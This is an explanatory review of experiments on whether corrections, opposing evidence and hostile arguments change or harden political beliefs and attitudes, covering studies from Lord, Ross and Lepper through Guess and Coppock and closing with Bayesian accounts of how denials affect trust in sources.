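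In the fourth experiment, Velez and Liu told the model to attack people's positions. Someone who wanted free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". The researchers also changed the questions, because most people had already given the highest possible answers to the old ones and could not have shown stronger attitudes. Two new scales measured how willing people were to defend their position in situations such as a public interview, and how willing they were to make sacrifices for it.

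People who read an attack on the position scored 0.19 points higher on willingness to defend it, and 0.18 points higher on willingness to bear costs, than people who read an unrelated text. The increase in willingness to defend the position is about a sixth of the difference on that measure between people who knew a lot about politics and people who knew little. The increase in willingness to bear costs is a little over half of the corresponding difference.

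Since both the tone and the questions had changed, this experiment alone couldn't show that the tone was responsible. The fifth therefore compared civil and vitriolic arguments using the new scales:

| Change compared with an unrelated text | Civil argument | Vitriolic argument |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to defend the position | −0.22 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Willingness to bear costs for it | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.20 |

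Only one of the two results from the fourth experiment appeared again. Velez and Liu conclude that only vitriolic arguments were polarising, which is slightly stronger than these figures support. On the scale where people hardened, the effects of civil and vitriolic arguments differed by 0.11 points, and each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.14. People softened on other measures after reading civil arguments, which is better evidence that civil arguments don't harden views.

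This is still the best evidence of real hardening from a survey experiment. Velez and Liu planned the test in advance, used about 2,000 people each time and repeated the main result, although they recruited both samples from the same platform. They filtered the model's writing and found no derogatory terms in it, so the attacks were mild by the standards of social media. However, the hardening they found was in an attitude. A woman who becomes more willing to make sacrifices for free college after someone insults her may not have changed any of her beliefs about what it would cost.

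### Evidence in hostile company

*Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (Kim, 2025) studied milder hostility and measured beliefs as well as attitudes. The study concerned whether the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law known as Obamacare, was raising healthcare costs or holding them down.

In the first study, 1,514 people read evidence for or against the law, or an unrelated message. Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the evidence, whichever side it favoured. Weak evidence moved them less than strong evidence, but neither kind drove the parties apart. When Kim asked them again, roughly 80 and 160 days later, most of the effect had gone, and unwelcome evidence had faded no faster than welcome evidence.

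The second study, with 4,506 people, added hostility in two ways. Before reading about the law, some partisans wrote what they liked about their own party and disliked about the other, while the rest wrote about their dissatisfaction with their own party. Some of the messages they then read included insults along with the evidence. One message in favour of the law called the Trump administration "irresponsible and despicable" and Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

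Kim measured attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100. When partisans had written about their own party's faults and then read a civil message, unwelcome evidence moved their attitudes to the law 6 points in its direction, and welcome evidence moved them 4. When Kim added either kind of hostility, or both, unwelcome evidence moved them only 3 points and welcome evidence 7. Beliefs about the law's effect on costs followed a similar pattern.

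On average, hostility halved the effect of unwelcome evidence without reversing it, but it still left the parties further apart. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both read a message in favour of the law in a hostile setting. If Democrats move 7 points towards supporting it and Republicans move 3, the gap between them grows by 4 points even though both have moved in the same direction. Kim directly estimates that the gap grew by about 5 points. Neither side has moved away from the evidence, but such a result is easy to report as backfire because people disagree more after reading the same facts.

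The random assignment of hostility is the study's main strength. People often reject unwelcome evidence for good reasons, as when a cancer doctor ignores a news story about a herbal cure, so rejection alone doesn't prove that they are protecting their side. Kim's groups started with similar knowledge and values, but the more hostile ones still learned less from evidence they didn't like. The writing task widened the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by only 6 or 7 degrees on a 100-degree scale.

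Another experiment, about which party manages the economy better, gave results like those of the first study. Kim's paper includes no second test of the hostility result, which comes from one survey about one law, with participants from Mechanical Turk. Kim did not question them again later to see whether the effect lasted.

Velez and Liu's attacks pushed people's views away from the argument, while Kim's insults only made the evidence less effective. One likely reason is that Velez and Liu's model attacked a position the reader had just said she cared deeply about, whereas Kim's messages mostly insulted politicians. Kim's messages also contained the same facts as the civil versions, so a reader who hated the tone could still learn from them.

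### A month of opposing tweets

People see thousands of messages on social media, whereas a survey experiment shows them one. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, ran a month-long experiment with Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account, without saying what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the messages.

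Everyone answered ten policy questions before and after, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who didn't. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The 0.12 figure includes Republicans who turned the offer down or ignored the tweets. Bail and colleagues also estimated an effect of 0.60 points for those who took part fully, the 53 Republicans who got every question right. Their method attributes the entire difference between everyone who received the offer and everyone who didn't to these full participants. If Republicans who followed the account but missed a few questions also became more conservative, 0.60 is too high. The estimate of 0.19 for everyone who followed the account throughout the month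 is safer.

The experiment measured attitudes to policy, and Bail and colleagues say they did not design it to test corrections of false claims. Republicans might have become more conservative without coming to believe more false claims. The researchers also do not know what caused the change. It might have come from seeing more politics of any kind, or from a dislike of prominent political figures. Kim suggests that the tweets may have exposed people to the abuse that is common in political arguments online. That would fit the results on hostility, but nobody varied the tone of the tweets to test it.

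Bail and colleagues asked others to repeat the work in different settings, and related experiments since then have had mixed results. *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (2021) describes one experiment in which people engaged with opposing news on social media and came to dislike the other side less, and another in which opposing views from experts pushed people further apart on an issue. According to *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), large experiments that changed what appeared in people's feeds had little effect on their attitudes. These studies used different messages and outcomes, so they are not direct repeats, but they give little reason to expect the Republican result every time.

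### What people share after a public correction

Being corrected in front of your followers is more embarrassing than reading a correction alone. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, tested what people do after a public correction. The team identified 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories, such as the claim that Ukraine was the biggest national donor to the Clinton Foundation. The researchers replied politely from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users, saying that the story might not be true and linking to a fact-check on the website Snopes.

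Over the next 24 hours, according to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the quality of the news sources these users retweeted fell by about 1%. The partisan slant of their retweets rose by slightly more than 1%, and the toxicity of the language by about 3%. The posts they wrote themselves didn't detectably change.

These are small changes in behaviour. The same article's subheading says that users "post even more misinformation" after a correction, which makes the finding sound broader than it is. Mosleh and colleagues didn't ask anyone whether they still believed the original story. Some of these users may have accepted the correction, felt embarrassed and then retweeted more carelessly for the rest of the day.

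David Rand, one of the researchers, favors distraction as the explanation. People write their own tweets slowly but retweet quickly, so a distraction should affect retweets more. The effects were also slightly larger when the correction came from an account that seemed to belong to the user's own party. They should have been smaller if anger at the other side were the cause.

The closest later study, which Mosleh also co-authored, is *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked at Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write these notes to correct or add context to a post, and X displays a note when people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. The researchers followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of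 their posts. They compared the posts that received notes with similar posts for which someone had proposed a note that X never displayed.

After a first correction, the number of original posts fell by an estimated 0.1%, with a margin of error of just under 3 percentage points. Chuai and colleagues also detected no overall change in the number of misleading posts. This agrees with the 2021 result for original tweets, but they didn't study reposts, so their study doesn't test the 2021 result for retweets.

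One subgroup did react differently. The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material in the four days before the correction, as rated by a GPT language model, published 10.2% more original posts afterwards than the comparison accounts did. The difference between this subgroup and other accounts remained significant after the researchers allowed for having tested 14 characteristics, so it is more convincing than most subgroup results.

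The evidence that they also posted more misinformation is weaker. Their misleading posts increased by an estimated 8.3%, but the increase was no longer significant after a similar adjustment, and the share of their posts that were misleading didn't detectably change. X also didn't assign the notes at random, so something else about the corrected accounts may have contributed to the increase. Chuai and colleagues couldn't tell whether the users had noticed the notes or believed them, and a user might accept that one post was wrong but keep posting as much as before.

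## People mark down evidence that still moves them

Much of the belief that facts drive people apart goes back to one experiment on the death penalty. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave students on both sides of the issue the same mixed evidence. The students gave higher ratings to the evidence they agreed with, and they said that reading all of it had made their views more extreme. The researchers warned that social science "will frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

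Later researchers have reproduced the lopsided ratings but have had much less success reproducing the polarisation, which appears mainly when people report how their own views changed. When Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment with comparisons that the original lacked, both sides' views moved towards the evidence they read, even when they had a low opinion of it.

### Two invented studies of the death penalty

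Lord and his colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half opposed. All 48 then read about two studies that the psychologists had made up. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it does not.

One study compared murder rates in pairs of neighbouring states, only one of which had the death penalty. The other compared rates in the same states before and after they adopted it. Some students read that the neighbouring-states study supported deterrence, and others read that it contradicted deterrence, so a preference for one method couldn't explain why they preferred one result.

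For each study, a student did the following:

1. She read a card with the result. She then reported how far it had changed her attitude to the death penalty and her belief that it deters murder, on scales from −8 to 8.
2. She read how the researchers had done the study and what critics said about it.
3. She rated how well they had done it and how convincing it was, again from −8 to 8, and explained her ratings in writing.
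4. She reported again how far her views had changed.

In 2014 Guess and Coppock gave the same materials, with the dates updated, to 118 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. The table compares the two sets of results.

| Average answer, from −8 to 8 | Supporters, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 1979 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | 4.00 | −2.1 | −1.54 |
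| How convincing: study finding no deterrence | −1.8 | −0.10 | 0.1 | 0.68 |
| Lead of the agreeable study | 3.2 | 4.10 | 2.2 | 2.22 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence | +1.4 | +2.76 | −1.8 | −3.46 |

In 2014, supporters rated the study that backed their view 4.10 points more convincing than the one that opposed it, and opponents showed the same preference by 2.22 points. Both groups also thought the study that backed their view was better conducted. The reported changes in belief were nearly twice as large as in 1979. Guess and Coppock think this may be because people answered with an online slider instead of, presumably, a pencil.

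Psychologists call this pattern of ratings biased assimilation. The name is misleading because assimilating a fact means taking it in, which the ratings don't measure.

The 1979 students seem at first to have shifted toward even the result that contradicted them. After reading only that result, supporters reported that their belief in deterrence had fallen by 0.9 points, and opponents reported that theirs had risen by 0.7. But once they had also read the study's details and criticisms, both groups reported that it had strengthened their original view. The early shifts were smaller in 2014, when supporters reported a fall of 0.28 and opponents a rise of 0.19.

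### Why the reports of change were misleading

To say how much her view has changed, a person has to compare what she thinks now with what she remembers thinking before. Suppose a supporter rates her belief in deterrence at 6 out of 7, writes out what is wrong with a study she disliked, and then rates her belief at 6 again. If a researcher now asks whether the evidence made her more or less sure, "more" is a natural way for her to say which side she is on, so her answer is closer to another rating of her belief than to a measure of change.

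Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies of the same phenomenon, using essays on two controversial issues. People again preferred the essays they agreed with, and this bias correlated with how much they said their attitudes had changed. Such self-reports rely on memory, which researchers can avoid by measuring attitudes before and after the reading and comparing them. According to Guess and Coppock, no one who has repeated the 1979 experiment with this direct measure has found that mixed evidence polarised people.

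Even the direct measure can't isolate the effect of the evidence, because all 48 students read both studies. Lord and his colleagues varied only the order of the results and the methods. To test their claim that mixed evidence makes supporters more supportive and opponents more opposed, they needed to compare these students with supporters and opponents who had read something else.

The students had also spent the session thinking about the death penalty and defending their judgements in writing, which might harden a person's view whatever the studies found. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a follow-up to the 1979 experiment, Kuhn and Lao (1996) argued that people's views change in such experiments simply because they think about the subject.

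Kuhn and Lao also separated two changes that other researchers had counted together as polarisation. Some people moved from a moderate opinion to an extreme one, which is polarisation in the ordinary sense. Kuhn and Lao found that this did happen, but infrequently. Others began without much of an opinion and formed a moderate one, which is not a move to an extreme.

### Six combinations of evidence

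The 118 people in the repeat were one of six groups in a larger experiment. Guess and Coppock first surveyed 1,659 people and invited back those with clear views on the death penalty. Of the 686 who took part, 287 were supporters and 395 were opponents. (The other four had no recorded position from the first survey.)

Everyone read two studies, each of which found that crime was lower with the death penalty, that it was higher, or that there was no clear pattern. Guess and Coppock chose each person's combination at random. At the end, they asked participants how certain they were that the death penalty reduces crime, from 1 (very certain that it doesn't) to 7 (very certain that it does).

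| The two studies | People | Average belief in deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Both found more crime | 117 | 3.27 |
| One found more crime, one was unclear | 116 | 3.11 |
| Both were unclear | 112 | 3.13 |
| One found more crime, one found less | 118 | 3.69 |
| One found less crime, one was unclear | 121 | 3.81 |
| Both found less crime | 102 | 4.13 |

The averages don't rise at every step. People who read two unclear studies ended up about as doubtful about deterrence as those who read that the death penalty increases crime. This is reasonable, since a policy that deters murder should leave a visible pattern.

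Guess and Coppock estimated the effects separately for supporters and opponents, adjusting for their prior beliefs. Each study in favour of deterrence raised opponents' belief in it by 0.31 points, and each study against it lowered supporters' belief by 0.36. Going from two studies against deterrence to two in favour raised belief by 0.96 points among supporters and 1.02 among opponents, about a sixth of the length of the scale.

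Welcome evidence had smaller effects than unwelcome evidence. A favourable study raised supporters' belief by 0.12 points, which was not statistically significant, and an unfavourable one lowered opponents' belief by 0.20. Supporters started near the top of the scale and opponents near the bottom, which left both little room to move further in the direction they already favoured, so the difference doesn't show that either group was unusually open-minded.

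The fairest test of the 1979 claim compares people who read one study on each side with people who read two unclear ones. If mixed evidence polarises, it should strengthen supporters' belief in deterrence and weaken opponents'. Guess and Coppock estimated that belief in deterrence was about 0.3 points higher after mixed evidence than after unclear evidence in both groups, although the difference was statistically significant only among opponents.

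Opponents rated the favourable study −1.54 for being convincing, yet reading such a study strengthened their belief in deterrence. These are averages, so the opponents who thought better of the study may account for most of the increase. Splitting people up by their ratings wouldn't show whether they do, because they gave those ratings after reading, and someone may call a study convincing because it has just convinced her.

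Guess and Coppock also followed the original design in having no group who read nothing, so they could not rule out that reading any study made both camps a little more stubborn. But opponents who read more evidence for deterrence ended up believing in it more strongly than those who read less, whereas a backfire effect would have weakened their belief.

Attitudes to the death penalty itself moved less. Going from two unfavourable studies to two favourable ones raised support by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, and only the supporters' response to unfavourable studies was statistically significant. An opponent can accept that executions might deter some murderers and still think the state should not kill people.

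### Videos about wages and graphs about guns

The same two researchers ran experiments on the minimum wage and gun control that mostly measured attitudes. For the minimum wage, 1,169 people from Mechanical Turk watched two short videos. The video blogger John Green and the former US labor secretary Robert Reich argued for an increase, while the economics professor Antony Davies and an actor argued against one. A small comparison group watched videos about the dull details of state wage laws.

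Opponents of a minimum-wage increase who saw two favourable videos scored 0.77 points higher on a seven-point scale of support than opponents who saw one video from each side. Among people who already wanted a high minimum wage, two unfavourable videos lowered support by 0.48 points and the hourly wage they thought right by $1.70. The dollar figure is weaker evidence of persuasion because some videos mentioned specific wages, which people may have copied. In both this experiment and the death-penalty one, smaller effects remained at least ten days later.

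People also rated how well made and how persuasive each video was, but in their article Guess and Coppock report only how the videos affected attitudes. The ratings would have been useful because the videos were closer than an academic study to the political arguments people usually encounter.

One result from the minimum-wage experiment fits polarisation better than the others do. Attitudes varied more among people who saw Reich and Davies, who took opposite sides, than among those who saw the dull videos. Backfire would produce this spread, but so would a pair of arguments that moved some people a long way and others hardly at all. Neither camp's average moved away from the evidence.

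Guess and Coppock ran their gun control experiment on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in late June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting at an Orlando nightclub. Backfire ought to have been easy to provoke then. Some people saw graphs from an invented study linking stricter gun laws to fewer gun deaths and assaults, others saw graphs linking them to more, and a control group saw neither.

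The graphs had almost no effect on a combined score from four policy questions. But on a simpler question, 93% of earlier supporters of stricter laws still supported them in the control group, compared with about 85% of those who saw the unfavourable graphs. That is a sizeable change for a few graphs at such a time, but Guess and Coppock had not registered this analysis in advance.

They also looked for backfire in subgroups. People who said gun control was unimportant to them came closest to showing it, as their combined score rose slightly after they saw evidence against gun laws. Motivated reasoning, however, predicts backfire in people who care a great deal. The rise was only marginally significant before correcting for the number of subgroups tested, and it was not significant after the correction.

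Guess and Coppock report 24 main estimates across the three experiments. Each experiment has estimates for the effects of favourable and unfavourable evidence on two outcomes, with supporters and opponents analysed separately. Twenty-three of the estimates are in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of those are statistically significant. The exception is the estimated effect of the unfavourable graphs on gun-control supporters' combined score, which was 0.04 points in the opposite direction, well within its margin of error.

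Guess and Coppock calculate that chance would almost never put 23 of 24 estimates in the right direction. Their test treats the estimates as independent, but each person supplied two of the outcomes, so the result is a bit less decisive than it looks. Only four of the 24 estimates are about belief, all from the death-penalty experiment. All four are in the right direction, and three are significant.

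The eight mistakes that *Errata* lists in the published article don't affect these counts. For example, one table appeared twice under different titles, and a few participant numbers were slightly off. The opponents' attitude change of 0.23 points given above is the corrected figure (the article had 0.22). An earlier correction by Guess and Coppock concerned the spread of answers in the gun-control experiment.

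Guess and Coppock's published estimate that 93% of people would respond positively to favourable evidence is less reliable. It comes from a statistical model that predicts each person's response from characteristics such as age and party. Rerunning the model for the list of corrections gave figures between 97.7% and 99.6%. Neither version can rule out individual backfire, because the model can't identify people who backfired for reasons the survey didn't cover.

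### How parallel is persuasion?

Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* is based on these experiments and many others. In a draft of the book, Coppock's main claim is that everyone who receives persuasive information responds by "updating their views in the same direction by about the same amount". If two people who start 40 points apart read the same evidence, they should move the same way and finish roughly 40 points apart. That would explain how people can keep disagreeing about politics even though evidence moves all of them.

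There is good evidence that people on opposing sides move in the same direction, but the claim that they move by about the same amount is harder to defend. In Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment, supporters' attitudes moved about three times as far as opponents', and the difference was statistically significant. Ideology also changed the size of the response in Wood and Porter's experiments, as did insults in Kim's. Guess and Coppock had suggested that people might respond differently in a real quarrel than when reading a dry account of a study.

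The claim is also limited to information and doesn't cover every political message. Guess and Coppock distinguish their results from research on party cues, such as the news that Republican leaders support a bill. Such news can move Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. This needn't involve any resistance to facts, since a voter who distrusts a party can sensibly treat its support for a bill as a reason to oppose it.

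A defender of the theory of motivated reasoning could also reply that parallel movement concerns how people respond to new evidence, and that we can learn little from it about how they formed their original views. Wishful thinking might have put two people 40 points apart, and it might still govern what they choose to read. When Coppock sent colleagues a draft of the opening chapter and the chapter on theories of reasoning, he told them he wanted to discuss "probably the shakiest portion" of the manuscript.

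### Ratings of arguments

The other experiments that researchers often cite as evidence of polarisation are in a 2006 article by the political scientists Taber and Lodge, on gun control and affirmative action. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger, which Taber and Lodge called the prior attitude effect. Participants also put more effort into arguing against the other side's case, which Taber and Lodge called disconfirmation bias. When participants could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose their own side's.

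Taber and Lodge reported that attitudes were stronger at the end than at the start, especially among people with strong opinions and a good knowledge of politics. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it would have pulled strong opinions towards the middle. But Coppock told Yale Alumni Magazine, for *Don't argue. Just talk data*, that the evidence for this kind of resistance is "based on weak research designs". Taber and Lodge's design was weak because it compared people's attitudes before and after they worked through arguments about the issue, but not with those of similar people who had read something else. The effort of judging and answering arguments may have hardened people's views by itself.

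Other psychologists drew conclusions about beliefs from ratings without considering the difference between them. Edwards (1996), who studied how people judge arguments about the death penalty, called their preference for arguments they agree with the "prior belief effect" and named polarisation of belief as one of its consequences. Polarisation might follow if people discarded every argument they rated poorly. But when an opponent of the death penalty rates an argument for deterrence 3 out of 10, that doesn't mean they give it no weight, let alone that it makes them think deterrence is less likely.

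Taber and Lodge's ratings and those from 1979 are still good evidence of how people judge arguments. Asking a politically mixed audience which of two arguments is better reveals a good deal about which conclusion its members already favoured.

### Trust in journalists who debunk

People can also mark down a correction when they agree with it. *Whose Pants Are on Fire?* (Stein and Meyersohn, 2024) compares trust in journalists who correct a false claim with trust in those who confirm a true one. *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* (Dolan, 2024) describes how 691 people rated the likely truth of eight claims about politics or economics. They then read a real fact-check of one of the claims, chosen at random, and rated the journalist.

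*Readers are more suspicious of journalists providing corrections than journalists providing confirmations* (Nieman Lab, 2024) reports that about 10% of people strongly distrusted a journalist who confirmed a claim, compared with about 22% for one who corrected a claim. One correction addressed a false claim that congressional salaries had risen by 231% in 30 years. A second experiment found the same result with marketing claims, including some about time-saving cooking tricks.

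Readers were more suspicious of a journalist who corrected a claim, even when they had already doubted the claim themselves. This was true of both liberals and conservatives, so political disagreement can't fully explain the low ratings. Readers also found corrections more surprising, wanted more evidence for them and more often suspected the journalist of exploiting the story. Stein thinks people have an intuitive rule against being negative, and that pointing out a falsehood breaks it.

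The articles were real, so journalists confirmed different claims from the ones they corrected, and some other difference between those claims may have affected trust. Stein and Meyersohn also used only claims that people found at least plausible, and readers might feel differently about a journalist who debunks something absurd. Still, the result appeared with both political and commercial claims, so it is less likely to be due to the particular claims chosen.

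Dolan reports that readers distrusted the correcting journalists more even when the correction had changed their minds, which shows the gap between disliking and disbelieving a message within a single group of people. But everyone in the experiment read a fact-check, so we can't tell how much of the change in belief it caused.

Three other teams did have suitable comparison groups. Li, Foley and colleagues ran two online experiments comparing an ordinary news story with one presented as a fact-check. The fact-check made people more accurate about the facts, but also more likely to think the story and its author were biased. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people, in which political fact-checks reduced false beliefs but made people trust the news less and see the media as more biased. Trust fell most when the correction contradicted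 a claim that suited the reader's own side. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*, tested what happens when a news organisation retracts its own story.

The table shows which experiments measured both ratings and views in the same people, and which had a comparison group for the views. It includes the fact-check of Trump's crime claims described earlier.

| Experiment | What people rated | How researchers measured their views | Comparison group for views? |
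|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards | Arguments | Ratings only | No |
| Lord and colleagues | Studies | People's own reports of change | No |
| Taber and Lodge | Arguments | Attitude, before and after | No |
| Stein and Meyersohn | Journalists | Belief, before and after | No |
| Guess and Coppock, death penalty | Studies | Belief and attitude | Yes |
| Guess and Coppock, minimum wage | Videos | Attitude | Yes |
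| Guess and Coppock, gun control | Nothing | Attitude | Yes |
| Nyhan and colleagues, crime | Article and crime statistics | Belief and attitude | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Story and journalist | Belief | Yes |
| *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* | News media | Belief | Yes |
| Freitag and colleagues | News outlet | Belief | Yes |

Freitag and colleagues measured both belief and trust on four-point scales, which makes the sizes of the two effects easy to compare. They showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the terrorist group ISIS. The CBC had actually published the man's story and later retracted it. Some participants then saw a second feed in which the CBC withdrew the report, while a control group saw nothing more about it.

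In the control group, 63% thought the claim that a Canadian had become an ISIS executioner was accurate, compared with 19% of those who saw the retraction. On the four-point scale, the retraction made beliefs 0.86 points more accurate and lowered trust in the CBC by 0.11 points. A tweet in which someone outside the CBC asked why it had relied on such a poor source improved accuracy by only 0.16 points and lowered trust by 0.06.

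The retraction's effect on belief was nearly eight times as large as its effect on trust. Readers had just learned that the CBC had published a false story, so it was reasonable for them to trust it slightly less. Their lower trust is therefore weaker evidence that people dislike being corrected than the lower ratings in Stein and Meyersohn's experiments, where the journalists were correcting other people's mistakes.

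## Why a low rating and a change of belief can go together

A reader who trusts a newspaper less after it corrects her may be reasoning well, even if the newspaper has made no mistake. Suppose she is fairly sure that a claim is true, and the paper says it is false. One of them is wrong and she can't tell which, so it makes sense for her to become less sure of the claim and also trust the paper less. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the size of each change.

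### What a denial does to belief and trust

Suppose a listener thinks a claim has an 80% chance of being true and a source has a 60% chance of being reliable. A reliable source is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one 50%. The source says the claim is false.

The listener considers four possible situations and multiplies the prior probability of each by the probability that the source would deny the claim in that situation.

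| Situation | Chance beforehand | Chance of a denial | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim true, source reliable | 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.048 |
| Claim true, source unreliable | 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| Claim false, source reliable | 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| Claim false, source unreliable | 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |

The products add up to 0.356, which is the chance she would have given to hearing a denial at all. Now that she has heard one, she divides by that total:

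belief in the claim = (0.048 + 0.160) ÷ 0.356 = 0.58

trust in the source = (0.048 + 0.108) ÷ 0.356 = 0.44

Her belief has fallen from 0.80 to 0.58 and her trust from 0.60 to 0.44. If the source had affirmed the claim instead, the same steps would have raised her belief to 0.92 and her trust to 0.69.

The denial left her trusting the source much less than the affirmation would have, but it also moved her belief further, by 22 points out of 100 rather than 12.

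Her trust fell because she expected a reliable source to deny this claim only 26% of the time, compared with 50% for an unreliable one. If she had thought the claim equally likely to be true or false, the denial would not have changed her trust in the source. If she had given the claim only a 0.20 chance of being true, the denial would have raised her trust to 0.69.

### When a denial would backfire

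The denial in this example could never have raised her belief, because the least reliable source she could imagine was no more accurate than a coin toss. Nyhan and Reifler's argument that distrust of the press can't explain backfire relies on the same assumption, that people ignore a source they distrust. But someone may think a source is wrong more often than right.

Suppose the listener gives the source only a 0.30 chance of being reliable, and thinks an unreliable source is right just 20% of the time. She then expects it to be right 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 41% of the time, and wrong the other 59%. It is more likely to deny a true claim than a false one, so its denial counts in the claim's favour:

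belief in the claim = (0.80 × 0.59) ÷ (0.80 × 0.59 + 0.20 × 0.41) = 0.85

Her belief rises from 0.80 to 0.85, while her trust in the source falls from 0.30 to 0.14. This backfire follows from Bayes' rule without any anger or threatened identity. But it happens only if she expects the source to be wrong more than half the time, which, with these accuracy figures, means she gives it less than a 43% chance of being reliable.

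*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, by Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), tested whether people ever treat a source this way. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convincing they found a claim (for example, that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough), then rated it again after learning who had made it. Ratings rose by 1.8 points on average when the source was reliable, such as a nurse, and fell by 0.7 when it was unreliable, such as a drug addict. In a repeat with different people, ratings rose by 2.2 points and fell by 1.7.

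The losses in belief suggest that people sometimes take a statement as evidence for its opposite. But people may also have first imagined an ordinary person making the claim, then lowered their rating when they learned the speaker was less trustworthy. The experiments can't rule this out because no group rated the claims twice without learning about the source.

Collins and colleagues also asked other participants to rate the source before and after hearing its claim. Expected claims raised its rated reliability by about half a point in both the first experiment and the repeat. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1 points in the first experiment but only 0.2 in the repeat, a drop too uncertain to distinguish from no change. These experiments therefore give weaker evidence that an unexpected message reduces trust in its source than the arithmetic implies.

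A distrusted source in politics is more often biased than reliably wrong. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) proposes a model in which a fully biased source says whatever suits its side, true or not. A simplified version of the first example above keeps the 0.60 chance that the source is reliable but replaces the coin toss with a partisan who would have denied the claim in any case. After a denial, the listener's belief falls from 0.80 to 0.66, while her trust falls from 0.60 to 0.28. If she were certain that the source was such a partisan, her belief would stay at 0.80.

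Bias of this kind can reduce a message's effect to zero but can't reverse it. That may be one reason experimenters have rarely found backfire, even with messages from political opponents.

Young and de‐Wit tested their model on 145 British participants, who read short conversations set in an imaginary country. In each one, a character told another what a source had said about a government policy, and participants judged what the listener should now believe. For every kind of source, the model's predicted average was within about 10 points of the participants' actual average on a 100-point scale. The researchers invented the country to keep participants' own politics from affecting their judgments, so the result shows that people understand how bias should affect a source's credibility, but not that they would judge their own party's sources by the same standard.

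### Why newspapers might tell readers what they expect

An editor who wants readers to think a newspaper is reliable has a reason to agree with them. If the editor's reporters find that the claim in the example is probably false, printing that would leave the reader's trust at 0.44, while printing the opposite would raise it to 0.69.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, built an economic model of why news outlets slant their reports. Its readers follow Bayes' rule and don't know how good each outlet is, so they think better of one whose reports match what they already believed. Outlets therefore slant their reports towards their customers' prior beliefs, even if readers don't enjoy hearing agreement and owners have no political aims.

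The slant can leave everybody worse off, including the outlets. Readers learn less from slanted reports, and if they know that outlets slant the news, they give an outlet less credit for a story that fits their beliefs. But an editor who stopped slanting while others continued would still look less competent whenever the truth was unexpected.

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant where readers get independent evidence of what is true. A wrong election prediction will soon make a newspaper look foolish, however welcome the prediction was, but the newspaper's reputation may never suffer if it misjudges the long-run effect of a tax cut.

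In *What Drives Media Slant?*, a study of American daily newspapers, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) measured how closely each paper's language resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress. They found substantial demand for news slanted towards readers' own politics. This fits the model, but we can't tell from sales figures alone whether readers buy a paper that shares their politics because they think it is more accurate or just because they enjoy reading it.

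### Do biased ratings show motivated reasoning?

Psychologists have often taken biased assimilation, such as the lopsided ratings in the death-penalty experiment, as evidence that people reason towards the conclusion they want. Coppock argues that it isn't, because people who only want to be accurate could give the same ratings.

His example is a group of people who think climate change is a hoax and that only 5% of studies are good. They think a good study has a 1% chance of finding that climate change is real, because they believe it isn't. They give a bad study a 95% chance of finding this, because they have heard that most studies do. When they read a study that finds climate change is real, they use Bayes' rule to conclude that it has about a 0.05% chance of being good. If the same study had found that climate change is a hoax, they would have given it a 51% chance of being good.

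Coppock's figures also show how a study that people rate very poorly can still persuade them, though he doesn't carry the calculation this far. Suppose the sceptics start by giving climate change a 1% chance of being real, and think that a good study always gets the answer right. After reading the unwelcome study, they lower the chance that it is good from 5% to 0.05%, but their belief in climate change rises from 1% to slightly over 1.05%, a tiny change in the direction of the evidence.

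The same reasoning applies to two other habits that researchers often attribute to motives. It makes sense to spend more effort criticising a study that has almost no chance of being good than one that might well be good. It also makes sense for someone short of time to read the sources she expects to be right, usually those that agree with her. The sceptics start from badly wrong beliefs, but neither wishes nor loyalties affect their reasoning.

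Defenders of motivated reasoning have long known about this problem. Coppock points out that the psychologist Ziva Kunda conceded in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, an influential 1990 article, that critics could explain all the existing evidence without motives. Kunda replied that motives work through ordinary thinking, by influencing which memories and rules of inference a person uses. Coppock doesn't find this convincing, because researchers can observe neither the motives nor the thinking.

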